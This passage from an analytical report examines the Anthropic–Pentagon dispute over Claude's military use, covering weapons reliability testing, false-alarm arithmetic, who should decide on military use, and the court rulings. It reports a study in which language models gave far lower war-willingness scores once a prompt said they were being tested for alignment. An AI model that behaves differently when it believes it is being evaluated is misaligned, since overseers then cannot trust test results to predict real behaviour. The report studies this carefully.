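Evidence about a model also has to be gathered again for each version, because developers replace a model like Claude with a newly trained one rather than patching it like ordinary software. Some of the evidence about the old model probably carries over, but nobody has a good way to tell how much. Changing suppliers raises the same problem. Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* cites a Defense One report that operators who replaced Claude would have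 to check again that the new models worked as the military expected.

The bigger difficulty is that the formula works only if the trials resemble real use, in the right proportions, and nobody knows in advance what the next war will look like. The inputs must also arise by chance, but an enemy who discovers the one input in 10,000 that makes the gun ignore a drone will use it every time.

A model may also behave differently because the situation looks like a test. Chupilkin asked 20 recent models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the odds of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Half the prompts opened with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

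That sentence cut the average score from 20.72 to 7.29, and scores fell in all 20 models, by between 5 and 27 points. The odds of success had the largest effect on the answers in 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12 models with it. This change happened mostly because the odds of success and public support lost influence. There was no clear overall increase in the weight the models gave to civilian lives.

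The cue was unusually blunt, and Chupilkin does not take the result as evidence of deception. An engineer testing a gun would not tell the model in the prompt that it was being tested. But a model may pick up on small differences between a simulated raid and a real one, and 30,000 trials without a failure would then show only how it behaves in simulations.

The department already does some testing apart from what its weapons policy requires. According to the US District Court, the department and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the answers with human ones. Anthropic called this process "rigorous and multilayered" in its appeal, where it needed to show that nobody could get a sabotaged model past the government. This praise is in slight tension with its claim that Claude is too unreliable for weapons,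 though the two are compatible if the tests cover the work Claude was doing but not lethal autonomy.

### False alarms when most vehicles are civilian

Even a low and well-measured error rate can produce many wrong attacks when real targets are rare. For example, a classifier might label each vehicle on a road as hostile or civilian and be right 99% of the time on both kinds. If 100 of every 10,000 vehicles are hostile, it will on average correctly label 99 of them as hostile and mislabel 99 civilian vehicles as hostile, so half the vehicles it labels hostile will be civilian.

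Suppose a classifier scans 100 hostile vehicles and 9,900 civilian ones. It flags 99 of the hostile vehicles and 1% of the civilian ones, which is another 99. Half of its 198 alarms are wrong. If a weapon fired at every alarm, it would hit as many civilian vehicles as hostile ones, even though the classifier's makers could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy.

The result depends heavily on the traffic:

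| Hostile share of vehicles | Correct alarms per 10,000 vehicles | Wrong alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

For only 1% of alarms to be wrong on the road where 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile, the classifier could mistake only about 1 civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a hostile one. To demonstrate that error rate by the 3/*n* rule, its makers would have to test it on about 30,000 civilian vehicles without a single mistake.

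A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If two independent classifiers, each 99% accurate, both had to agree, they would flag 98 of the hostile vehicles and only one civilian vehicle. But two copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistake about, for example, a farm truck with a long pipe on its roof, and so may two different models trained on similar pictures.

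### The objections

Soldiers also kill the wrong people, so an argument that demands zero errors from models would disqualify humans as well. The sensible standard is whether the model does better than the people it would replace, which could be much easier to show. If soldiers doing a particular job made a grave mistake in 1 decision out of 100, 300 representative trials without a grave mistake would be enough to show that the model was better.

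Nobody in this dispute has compared the judgment of autonomous weapons with that of professional troops. Amodei wrote that the weapons cannot be relied on for the judgment these troops show every day, but he did not cite a measurement of either. The nearest evidence is about strategy. Payne describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models, now old, were markedly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

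Average error rates also don't show how widely a single mistake can be repeated. One soldier's misjudgment is usually limited to that soldier, but if a thousand guns run the same model, the same input can cause the same mistake in all of them before anyone notices.

Another objection is that navies have let guns like the Phalanx fire by themselves for decades, so there is no reason to object to autonomous weapons now. One answer, from the table of alarms, is that very little that flies fast and straight at a warship in wartime is civilian, and the gun applies a short list of criteria that engineers can read. Accepting that gun gives little reason to accept a general model that chooses among vehicles on a road. It does show that autonomy itself is not the problem, and that the place and the task matter more. Someone could confine a language model to an equally simple job, but it is hard to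 see why they would use one for that.

Supporters of narrow systems are partly right that engineers can verify them. The makers of an image classifier know what goes in and what can come out, and they can freeze it and test it on a large set of labelled pictures. But "verify" is too strong a word, because the classifier, like a frontier model, learned from examples and can fail on a strange image. Anthropic's argument is about frontier models, and it gives no reason to reject a narrow classifier with a good record in the conditions where the military will use it. That record does not extend to a language-model agent that somebody later connects to the classifier.

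The objection that models improve quickly is harder to assess. Some evidence supports it. Li and colleagues found that the best closed models broke the law far less often than small ones, and that models that wrote out their reasoning first committed fewer violations. The models in Drinkall's study are also several generations old. But Chupilkin tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and one sentence about testing still changed every model's behaviour.

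Improvement also makes the remaining failures harder to find, because rarer failures take more trials to detect and each release has to be tested again. The problem isn't necessarily permanent, and Amodei limited Anthropic's claim to "today". Fast progress is a reason to review the restriction often, perhaps with every major release, but a poor reason to drop it before anyone has done the trials.

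### Which uses the argument covers

The argument is strongest when a general-purpose model chooses the targets, the weapon fires, and nobody can intervene. Amodei's statement defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop "entirely", and Anthropic described the forbidden use to the court as lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". This wording may well allow a gun that fires by itself while an operator watches. The complaint also cites an NBC News story whose headline reported that Anthropic said the military can use its systems for missile defence.

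Security Management reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the department did not want the forbidden use either, meaning AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He did not claim that the models were reliable enough for such weapons.

The argument that models are too poorly understood to be trusted with weapons also applies to uses that Anthropic's restriction allows. If a model puts a school on a target list, it has made the same mistake whether a gun fires automatically or an officer approves the strike. The only difference is that the officer has a chance to catch it, so the case for allowing the advisory use depends on how reliably officers catch such mistakes in practice. The published studies test planning and advice, so their results are more direct evidence against the uses Anthropic permits than against the one it forbids.

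In a brief that supported neither side, human rights groups argued that Anthropic's red line overlooks the danger that semi-autonomous uses of AI pose to civilians, according to Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026). The director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called Anthropic's standards "a bare minimum of responsible conduct" in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. The argument that today's models are too poorly understood to be trusted has much less force for drafting supply orders or summarising reports, where somebody can usually find and correct an error before it hurts anyone.

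Evidence could settle the question for a particular weapon. The military would have to choose one version of the model, one type of target and one kind of setting, and state in advance what failure rate it would accept, preferably based on how often soldiers fail at the same task. It would then need enough trials without a failure to support that rate, in conditions the model could not distinguish from real use. A separate team acting as the enemy would also have to try hard to make the system fail, using any input it chose, and not succeed. Passing would cover only that version, target type and setting, so an anti-drone gun at a desert base might pass years before a weapon that targets vehicles in a city.

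Researchers could instead try to understand a model's internal workings well enough to predict its failures before they happen. That would reduce the number of trials needed, perhaps by a lot, but no study of military models has yet relied on this approach. The military has the test ranges and combat data, and the developer knows how it trained the model, so gathering either kind of evidence would probably require both to contribute. Amodei wrote in February that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making these systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

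## Who should decide how a military uses a model: its developer or the government?

Better tests could show how often a model would misdirect a weapon, but not who should decide whether that rate is acceptable. Whether the developer should have any say is a question of ethics and political authority, and the answer depends partly on the developer's reasons for refusing a military use.

### "Not ready" and "wrong"

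A developer may refuse a military use because its model cannot yet do the job safely, or because it thinks nobody should use a machine for that job. A refusal based on safety should end once the model is good enough, but improving the model doesn't address the objection that the use itself is wrong.

Anthropic has objected to fully autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability and to mass surveillance of Americans on grounds of democratic values. In an interview recorded hours after Hegseth's order, published by CBS News as *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said the company was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons". He had written the day before that surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. A more reliable model would weaken the objection to weapons, but it would also make mass surveillance more effective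 and so, if anything, strengthen the objection to surveillance.

Fourteen scholars who supported Anthropic in court also object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds. Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) argue that a just act of war requires a human to judge whether the particular use of force is proportionate and whether civilians are safe from it. They consider such judgments a matter of practical wisdom, which pattern matching cannot replace. They would therefore reject lethal autonomous weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable".

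A lot depends on the word "particular", but the theologians' brief does not say how specific a judgment has to be. An officer who switches on an automatic gun for one night, at one base, has made some judgment about what it may shoot at. The theologians would presumably call that judgment too general.

Amodei gave CBS a further reason that doesn't fit neatly into either category. He described an army of 10 million drones controlled by one person or a small group. Even if the drones never hit the wrong target, there would be no soldiers who could refuse an order, and he wanted a public discussion about "who can say no". Better models would not fix this, though new rules might, so part of Anthropic's objection could remain even if models became reliable.

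A developer's technical and moral objections have different kinds of authority. Anthropic knows more than a general does about how Claude fails, so its opinion on whether Claude is ready for a military use carries some weight. But it has no special knowledge of whether a machine should ever be allowed to decide to kill. The company needs no expertise to refuse on moral grounds, since people may decline to do what they believe is wrong, but its refusal gives the government no reason to think the company is right.

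A company that says "not yet" should also give its customer some idea of what would change its mind. Unless Anthropic states what failure rate it would accept, the department could reasonably wonder whether the company will ever agree.

### The developer's case

Anthropic's most specific argument is that it knows its own models. Amodei told CBS that a model does some things reliably and others not, and that "we are a good judge" of which. The department also tests models, but it sees only the finished product, while the developer has watched many versions fail during training.

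He also argued that Anthropic is a private company and can "choose to sell or not sell whatever we want", while the department can buy from someone else. Rozenshtein (2026) agrees in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that companies may choose their customers and their terms. This is probably the easiest argument to accept, because it does not depend on Anthropic being right about the weapons, but for the same reason it does not show that refusing was wise.

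Complicity is another concern, because a seller who expects a product to kill the wrong people and sells it anyway shares some of the moral blame, whatever its legal liability. Amodei said Anthropic did not want to sell something that "could get innocent people killed". How much blame the seller bears depends on what it knew and how directly its product contributed. An officer's approval may reduce the seller's share but does not obviously remove it, so a company that took complicity very seriously would also worry about the target lists that Anthropic permits.

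### The comparison with an aircraft

Both sides compare AI models to aircraft. CBS interviewer Jo Ling Kent pointed out that Boeing builds aircraft for the military without telling it how to use them. Rozenshtein similarly argues that Lockheed Martin should not sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then choose its missions. According to a study guide to another interview, *Anthropic's CEO explains why he took on the Pentagon*, Amodei likens his company to an aircraft manufacturer that tells customers about operating limits.

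Aircraft makers state limits on how their planes are flown, but they don't choose missions. A flight manual gives a maximum speed that applies equally on a training flight and a bombing raid, whereas a rule against bombing a certain city would restrict the mission, whatever the plane's speed. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare is closer to a speed limit, even though it names a use, because its main justification is how the product performs and it applies in any war against any enemy. The surveillance restriction is not like a flight limit, since Claude might be very good at surveillance.

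The comparison with aircraft is weaker on evidence. Engineers find an aircraft's limits by flying it close to them and by loading test airframes on the ground until they break. Anthropic has never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, so its ban on that use reflects the limit of its testing, which may or may not be near the point where Claude would fail.

Exceeding the limit also has different consequences for aircraft and models. In an emergency, a pilot can fly faster than the manual allows, and the air force then deals with the damage. Under Anthropic's usage policy, the equivalent decision is a breach of contract. If models were like aircraft, the developer would state the limit, refuse to vouch for anything beyond it, and leave the decision to the commander. One reply is that a pilot who overstresses an aircraft mostly endangers the people on board, whereas a misdirected weapon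 kills people who never accepted the risk. That is a good reason to forbid the use, but it doesn't show that the developer should be the one to forbid it.

Amodei's own answer to the Boeing question was that AI is new. A general has a fair idea of how an aircraft works, he said, while the computation that goes into AI models doubles every four months. Kent asked whether the government could ever catch up at that pace. Amodei replied that there is "only catching up once", because only two uses are in dispute. That is uncertain, since more capable models will probably raise new problems. At best, his argument applies only until the armed forces have enough experts of their own.

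The comparison supports a developer's duty to state what its model cannot safely do and its right not to vouch for uses beyond those limits. It gives only limited support to a contractual ban.

### The government's case

Elected officials and the commanders under them, unlike a company's chief executive, have to answer for a war. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of President Trump's first administration, made this the central argument of its court brief supporting the government. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026), the institute's chief legal officer says that operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure".

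TechYes' *Pentagon designates anthropic supply chain risk ai standoff* reproduces a post in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that a company cannot sell AI to the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things".

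Michael's main example was missile defence. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he imagined a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would shoot at such missiles partly from space. Michael told Pirate Wires that it is impractical to station people in orbit to aim, so AI might have to tell a missile from a decoy and choose the weapon. He considered the risk low because the system would be in space, aiming at something that was coming to attack it. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep on their base.

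These jobs are strong candidates for automation. A missed missile could destroy a city, while a wasted interceptor mostly costs money, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms here than on a road full of civilian cars. It is less clear why these jobs would need a general-purpose model like Claude rather than a narrow one.

The examples also don't require Anthropic to drop its restriction altogether, because the parties could write an exception for missile defence in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that a company spokesman said every draft of Anthropic's terms allowed missile defence. The spokesman also said it was "patently false" that officers would have to call Anthropic for permission during an attack.

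Michael himself says that Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and then for a drone swarm. His better argument is that a list of exceptions will always be incomplete, because he "can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military will need. The contract could be much shorter than 20 years, but a commander who discovers a new need while under attack cannot wait for lawyers to amend it.

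The problem gets worse as forces come to depend on a product. When Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline, Claude was the only model in use for the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). "The problem for these guys is they are that good," a defence official said. Amodei told CBS that officers expected losing Claude to set them back six to twelve months or longer.

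The AFPI distinguishes between declining to sell and selling with conditions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that it may not become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael put the practical worry more bluntly, asking for a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle".

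Finally, rivals may face no such limits. An opinion piece on Fox News argues that no technology executives in Beijing are refusing the Chinese military access to AI. Rosen reports in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that Chinese state-affiliated commentators presented the dispute as proof that China's system, which joins civilian and military development, works better.

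### What each side says in reply

Anthropic answers the charge of a veto by saying that it never exercised one. Amodei wrote that the company had not objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He told CBS that Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of the uses the department wanted, and that as far as he knew nobody in the field had run into the restrictions on the rest.

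The department could reply that a restriction still limits it even if it has not yet blocked anything the department wanted to do. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, took roughly this position in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*. He said the department had "no interest" in either forbidden use but would not let any company dictate terms for its operational decisions. Since neither side expected the forbidden uses soon, they were arguing mostly about who would decide on them later.

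A company has something like a veto if it must approve each exception while missiles are in the air. If it states a limit before the sale, the military can plan around the limit or buy something else, as it does with a truck that cannot cross deep water. Anthropic's written restrictions were stated in advance, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them during an operation. The disputed telephone call would have been much harder to defend than those restrictions.

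The argument from democracy also favors the government less clearly than Hegseth suggests. According to Rosen, the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions when it awarded the contract in July 2025. An elected government can bind itself by contract, and does so with every supplier. Lawfare reports that Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" and objected to a company setting policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", but Congress has not required the department to use AI in autonomous weapons either.

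A promise to stay within the law also settles less than the department suggests. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) points out that "any lawful use" raises particular concerns because of how the current administration understands its duties under international law. If the same officials interpret the law and give the orders, a promise to act lawfully restrains them less.

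Amodei partly agrees with his critics about China. He told CBS that the United States may at some point need fully autonomous weapons to keep up. But he argues that the technology is not ready, and a rival's willingness to use an unreliable weapon doesn't make it more reliable. That argument is weaker if an unreliable weapon still works better than the alternative, which might happen in a war where jamming has cut off every remotely piloted drone from its operator.

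A developer's knowledge of how its model fails is a reason to warn the military. But the military may know things the developer doesn't, such as how badly its soldiers are doing without the weapon, and this weakens the developer's claim to decide. A decision to use an imperfect weapon has to weigh both kinds of knowledge. Anthropic can estimate the chance of a mistake, but it has no good way to judge what the military loses by waiting.

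The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Amodei wrote that it is the department's "prerogative" to choose other contractors, and Thayer says a company may decline the business. Rozenshtein thinks these points resolve the matter in principle, because Anthropic can keep its red lines and the Pentagon can find another vendor. He tests this by imagining a different president in 2029 who wants to drop xAI because it refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. People who side with Anthropic against Trump would probably want that president to be free to drop xAI.

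Conditions on a product that the military already depends on are harder to judge. Dependence seems to justify asking a supplier for plenty of notice, clear terms and help with the changeover, all of which Anthropic offered, but it doesn't obviously justify demanding that the supplier drop terms the department had already accepted. Courts have disagreed on whether the government may legally go further and punish the supplier.

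### Leaving it to the legislature

Many commentators think Congress should decide, rather than the developer or the Pentagon. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules because the alternative is private haggling between a defence secretary and a chief executive. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) and the Fox News piece also call for Congress to act. Amodei told CBS that in the long run it is "Congress's job", though he added that Congress does not move fast.

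This view also has a practical basis, since one company's refusal does not stop the government from buying a similar model elsewhere, as OpenAI's agreement showed. Rozenshtein points out that only legislation would survive a change of supplier or president. Congress could regulate what the military may buy, or what companies must build into the systems they sell.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, describe the underlying problem with a small model. Each institution chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, while its competitors average *r̄*. Its payoff is

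β(1 − *r*)*r̄* + γ*r* − κ*r*²

β is the advantage of taking military work that others decline, γ is the prestige that comes from restraint, and κ is the cost of restraint. If every institution makes its best choice and all end up at the same level, restraint settles at γ/(β + 2κ). The paper's default values give 0.3/(0.8 + 1.2), or 0.15. These values are assumptions, so 0.15 is not a measurement of actual restraint, but the formula shows that restraint falls as the advantage of taking military work grows.

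Sahoo and colleagues want institutions, and not only Congress, to have power over transfers and deployments. They propose a legally protected veto, with triggers set in advance, collective decisions, a right of appeal and protection from retaliation. They have mainly universities and research funders in mind. At a company like Anthropic, this procedure would be more predictable than a chief executive's judgment, so it would answer part of Michael's complaint. But it would not satisfy Hegseth, because unelected people could still block a lawful military decision.

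Congress could write general rules for military AI or approve particular systems before they are deployed. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews new bills that would set such rules. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, suggests that the executive branch should need congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. This would give the decision to elected officials who do not command the forces, but it would be slow, and much of the information legislators need is secret or held by the developer.

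A statute would settle the dispute over whether autonomous weapons are ready better than the dispute over whether they are moral. Congress could require a weapon to pass a test run by someone other than the developer or the commander who wants to use it, and the developer's opinion on readiness would then matter much less. But if Congress decided that autonomous weapons were acceptable, the Catholic theologians would still think they were wrong, and a company that agreed with them would still have to decide whether to help.

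### Making models replaceable

The military could also make sure that no single supplier's terms matter much. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) sets out a design for this. It defines "decision sovereignty" as the state keeping control of six things: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks are divided among models, which version runs, what limits apply, what the system records, and who gives final approval.

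They list five ways in which a supplier can gain influence without holding any command:

- It can write restrictions into the model or the contract.
- It can change the model's behaviour through an update.
- It can withdraw the service, or threaten to.
- It can know things about the model's behaviour that the customer cannot check.
- Its product can gradually shape what officers regard as normal.

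Wei and Shu propose putting the model behind software that the state owns. At an air base, for example, a commercial model might still rank incoming drones, but the military's software would convert the ranking into a standard format, apply the base's own rules, record what happened and send the result to an officer. If the supplier withdrew, engineers would connect another model to the same software, or the base would fall back on a simpler mode. Wei and Shu would judge a system by whether its mission could continue after one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

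The government's strongest argument is that it depends on Claude, and the proposal addresses this by making Claude easier to replace. A department that can easily switch to another model has little reason to force Anthropic to change its terms, and Anthropic can refuse without soldiers losing tools they need.

Replacing a model is hard in practice because the military has to test the new one for each job. Hegseth gave the department up to six months to stop using Anthropic's products, and it reported in September, about seven months after his order, that it had finished. Wei and Shu ran no experiment, so nobody knows how much their design would shorten such a switch. The design also works only if at least one capable supplier accepts the military's terms, or if the military can run a publicly available model itself.

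Being able to replace the model would also make the developer a weaker check on the military. The state would then set the limits in its own software, so the legislature would again have to decide what they should be. In Wei and Shu's design, that software would never let a model's output directly trigger the use of force. A government that adopted the whole design would no longer be bound by Anthropic's contract, but it would be bound by a stricter rule, which would apparently forbid Michael's automatic laser.

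### What the public thinks

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the results of an online survey about military AI, which the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026, shortly before the dispute became public. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and five members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland).

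Respondents rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

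People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the fully autonomous defence system lowest, but its average fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The midpoint is 4, though the paper gives it as 3.5.) The item described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive one would have met more principled opposition.

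Support for military uses of AI was more closely related to people's general view of AI than to their view of lethal autonomy. Each extra point of belief in AI's benefits went with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, and each extra point of hawkishness went with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to overall support (−0.01), though it went with lower support for the autonomous defence system. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use (0.10). They may fear that other countries will have it, which is close to the government's argument about rivals, but the survey cannot show whether that is the reason.

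These results would be useful to a legislature. They suggest that a rule requiring human control over lethal force would address the use people like least, and that a general ban on military AI would have little support. They are less useful for predicting wartime opinion, because the sample left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel.

The survey didn't ask whether a developer should be able to refuse, so it doesn't show whether the public sides with Anthropic or Hegseth. Public opinion also can't establish whether a model is reliable enough, which requires testing. A majority can authorise its government to use autonomous weapons, but that would not by itself oblige a company to supply them if the company believes they are morally wrong.

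## Can a government punish or compel a developer that refuses?

The Department of Defense does not have to buy Claude, and Anthropic has never argued that it does. Rita Lin, the federal district judge hearing Anthropic's California lawsuit, wrote in *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that everyone in the case agreed the department could stop using Claude and look for a vendor that allows "all lawful uses". She declined to say who was right about autonomous weapons, which she considered a question of public policy. The lawsuits are about what the government did beyond ending its use of Claude.

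### The measures

President Trump's order of 27 February applied to all federal agencies, not just the military, and he wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. Lin pointed out that the order would have barred even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Trump gave departments that relied on Claude six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time.

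A little over an hour later, Hegseth extended the ban to private companies, posting that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have required a firm that made boots for the army to give up a customer-service chatbot built on Claude. Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited a statute.

Two formal designations followed, in letters dated 3 March. Each declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, but under a different law:

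- 10 U.S.C. § 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. Lawfare traces it to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service got into the department's classified networks through malware on a USB drive.
- 41 U.S.C. § 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It has a broader definition of risk, and the heads of other agencies can use it too.

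According to Lin, the government had never before given the § 3252 label to an American company. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that it would lose 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. The government offered no evidence against these estimates.

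### The reasons in Michael's memorandum

Nearly all of the government's justification is in a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. As the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes it, Michael described a risk that grew in stages. It began as "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". It increased when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when, by his account, the company asked for a role in approving operations. Anthropic then began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, its leadership questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation.

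That operation was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that, according to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding.

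The evidence before Lin did not show whether the Anthropic executive's question reflected doubt about Claude's ability to do the job, a moral objection to the operation, or something else. Michael named no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before 27 February that the company did not object to it. Such a question seems weak evidence that a supplier is planning sabotage, though an officer might well find it unwelcome during a conflict.

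The government's main fear also changed as the case went on. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train its own "moral and policy judgments" into a future model.

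### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked both posts and the § 3252 designation. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

Her free-speech ruling starts from the rule that the government may not punish people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to show that it would have responded the same way even without the speech.

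Lin relied heavily on what the officials had written. Hegseth began his post by accusing Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael listed the company's behaviour in the press among the reasons for distrust in his memorandum. The two usage restrictions had been in place the whole time the department was vetting and praising Anthropic. Nobody in the department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news.

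The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin reasoned that if, on the government's own theory, the department feared Anthropic would secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, signing the contract would not have removed that fear. The argument is clever, but it may overlook that a customer can reasonably trust a supplier more once the supplier has agreed to the terms.

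The government also has more freedom to react to speech by its contractors than by the general public. Lin held that this did not help the government, because a customer has no power to ban other companies from dealing with a supplier. At oral argument, she asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

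The Constitution generally requires the government to give a person notice and hear their side before it takes away a legal right, unless the matter is urgent. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger this requirement, but Anthropic had also lost its right to compete for federal work, so the requirement applied. Lin found no urgency. She thought a hearing would have mattered because Michael's memorandum rested on a mistake about Anthropic's access to its deployed models, and the company could easily have corrected it.

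The statutory definition was another obstacle. Section 3252 covers only an "adversary" that might sabotage a system, secretly build something harmful into it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts and hacking. A supplier that argues openly about its contract, however stubbornly, is doing neither. She added that many defence suppliers could hide something in a software update, so that ability alone could not set Anthropic apart.

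She also found the designation arbitrary, meaning that the stated reasons did not fit the evidence:

- Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted the conclusion but discussed no alternatives.
- The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
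- Michael told Amodei that a deal was "very close" the day after the designation.
- In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

Lin concluded that the security reasons were a pretext. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, though he never withdrew it. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had barely developed the argument. Lin left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

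### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Only the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic had to contest the § 4713 designation there, in a separate case.

On 8 April three judges refused to suspend that designation while they considered it. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war. The decision made Lin's injunction much less useful, because the government could still keep Claude out of military systems under one statute while she blocked it from using the other.

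In its April order, published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. Circuit also said that Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

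The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September, by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority's reading depends on the word "manipulate". The 2018 act's definition is met if "any person" could manipulate how a product is designed or operated and so deny the customer one of its functions. Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

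Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch or back door, so it could not deny the department anything. The majority did not need one. Its reasoning seems to go like this:

1. Anthropic shapes what each new version of Claude will do by training it.
2. The military needs new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".
3. Anthropic has said that it will not support some lawful uses.
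4. A future version may therefore fail to do something lawful that the military wants.

On this view, ordinary training is a way of manipulating the product, and a trained refusal denies one of its functions.

Lin had considered much the same risk but gave it little weight, because the department tests every new model and decides when to install it. The majority's reply is partly persuasive, because a department that rejects every doubtful update is left with an ageing model, which is a serious disadvantage when models improve this quickly. But an ageing model is mainly a reason to change suppliers, which the department could do without designating anyone.

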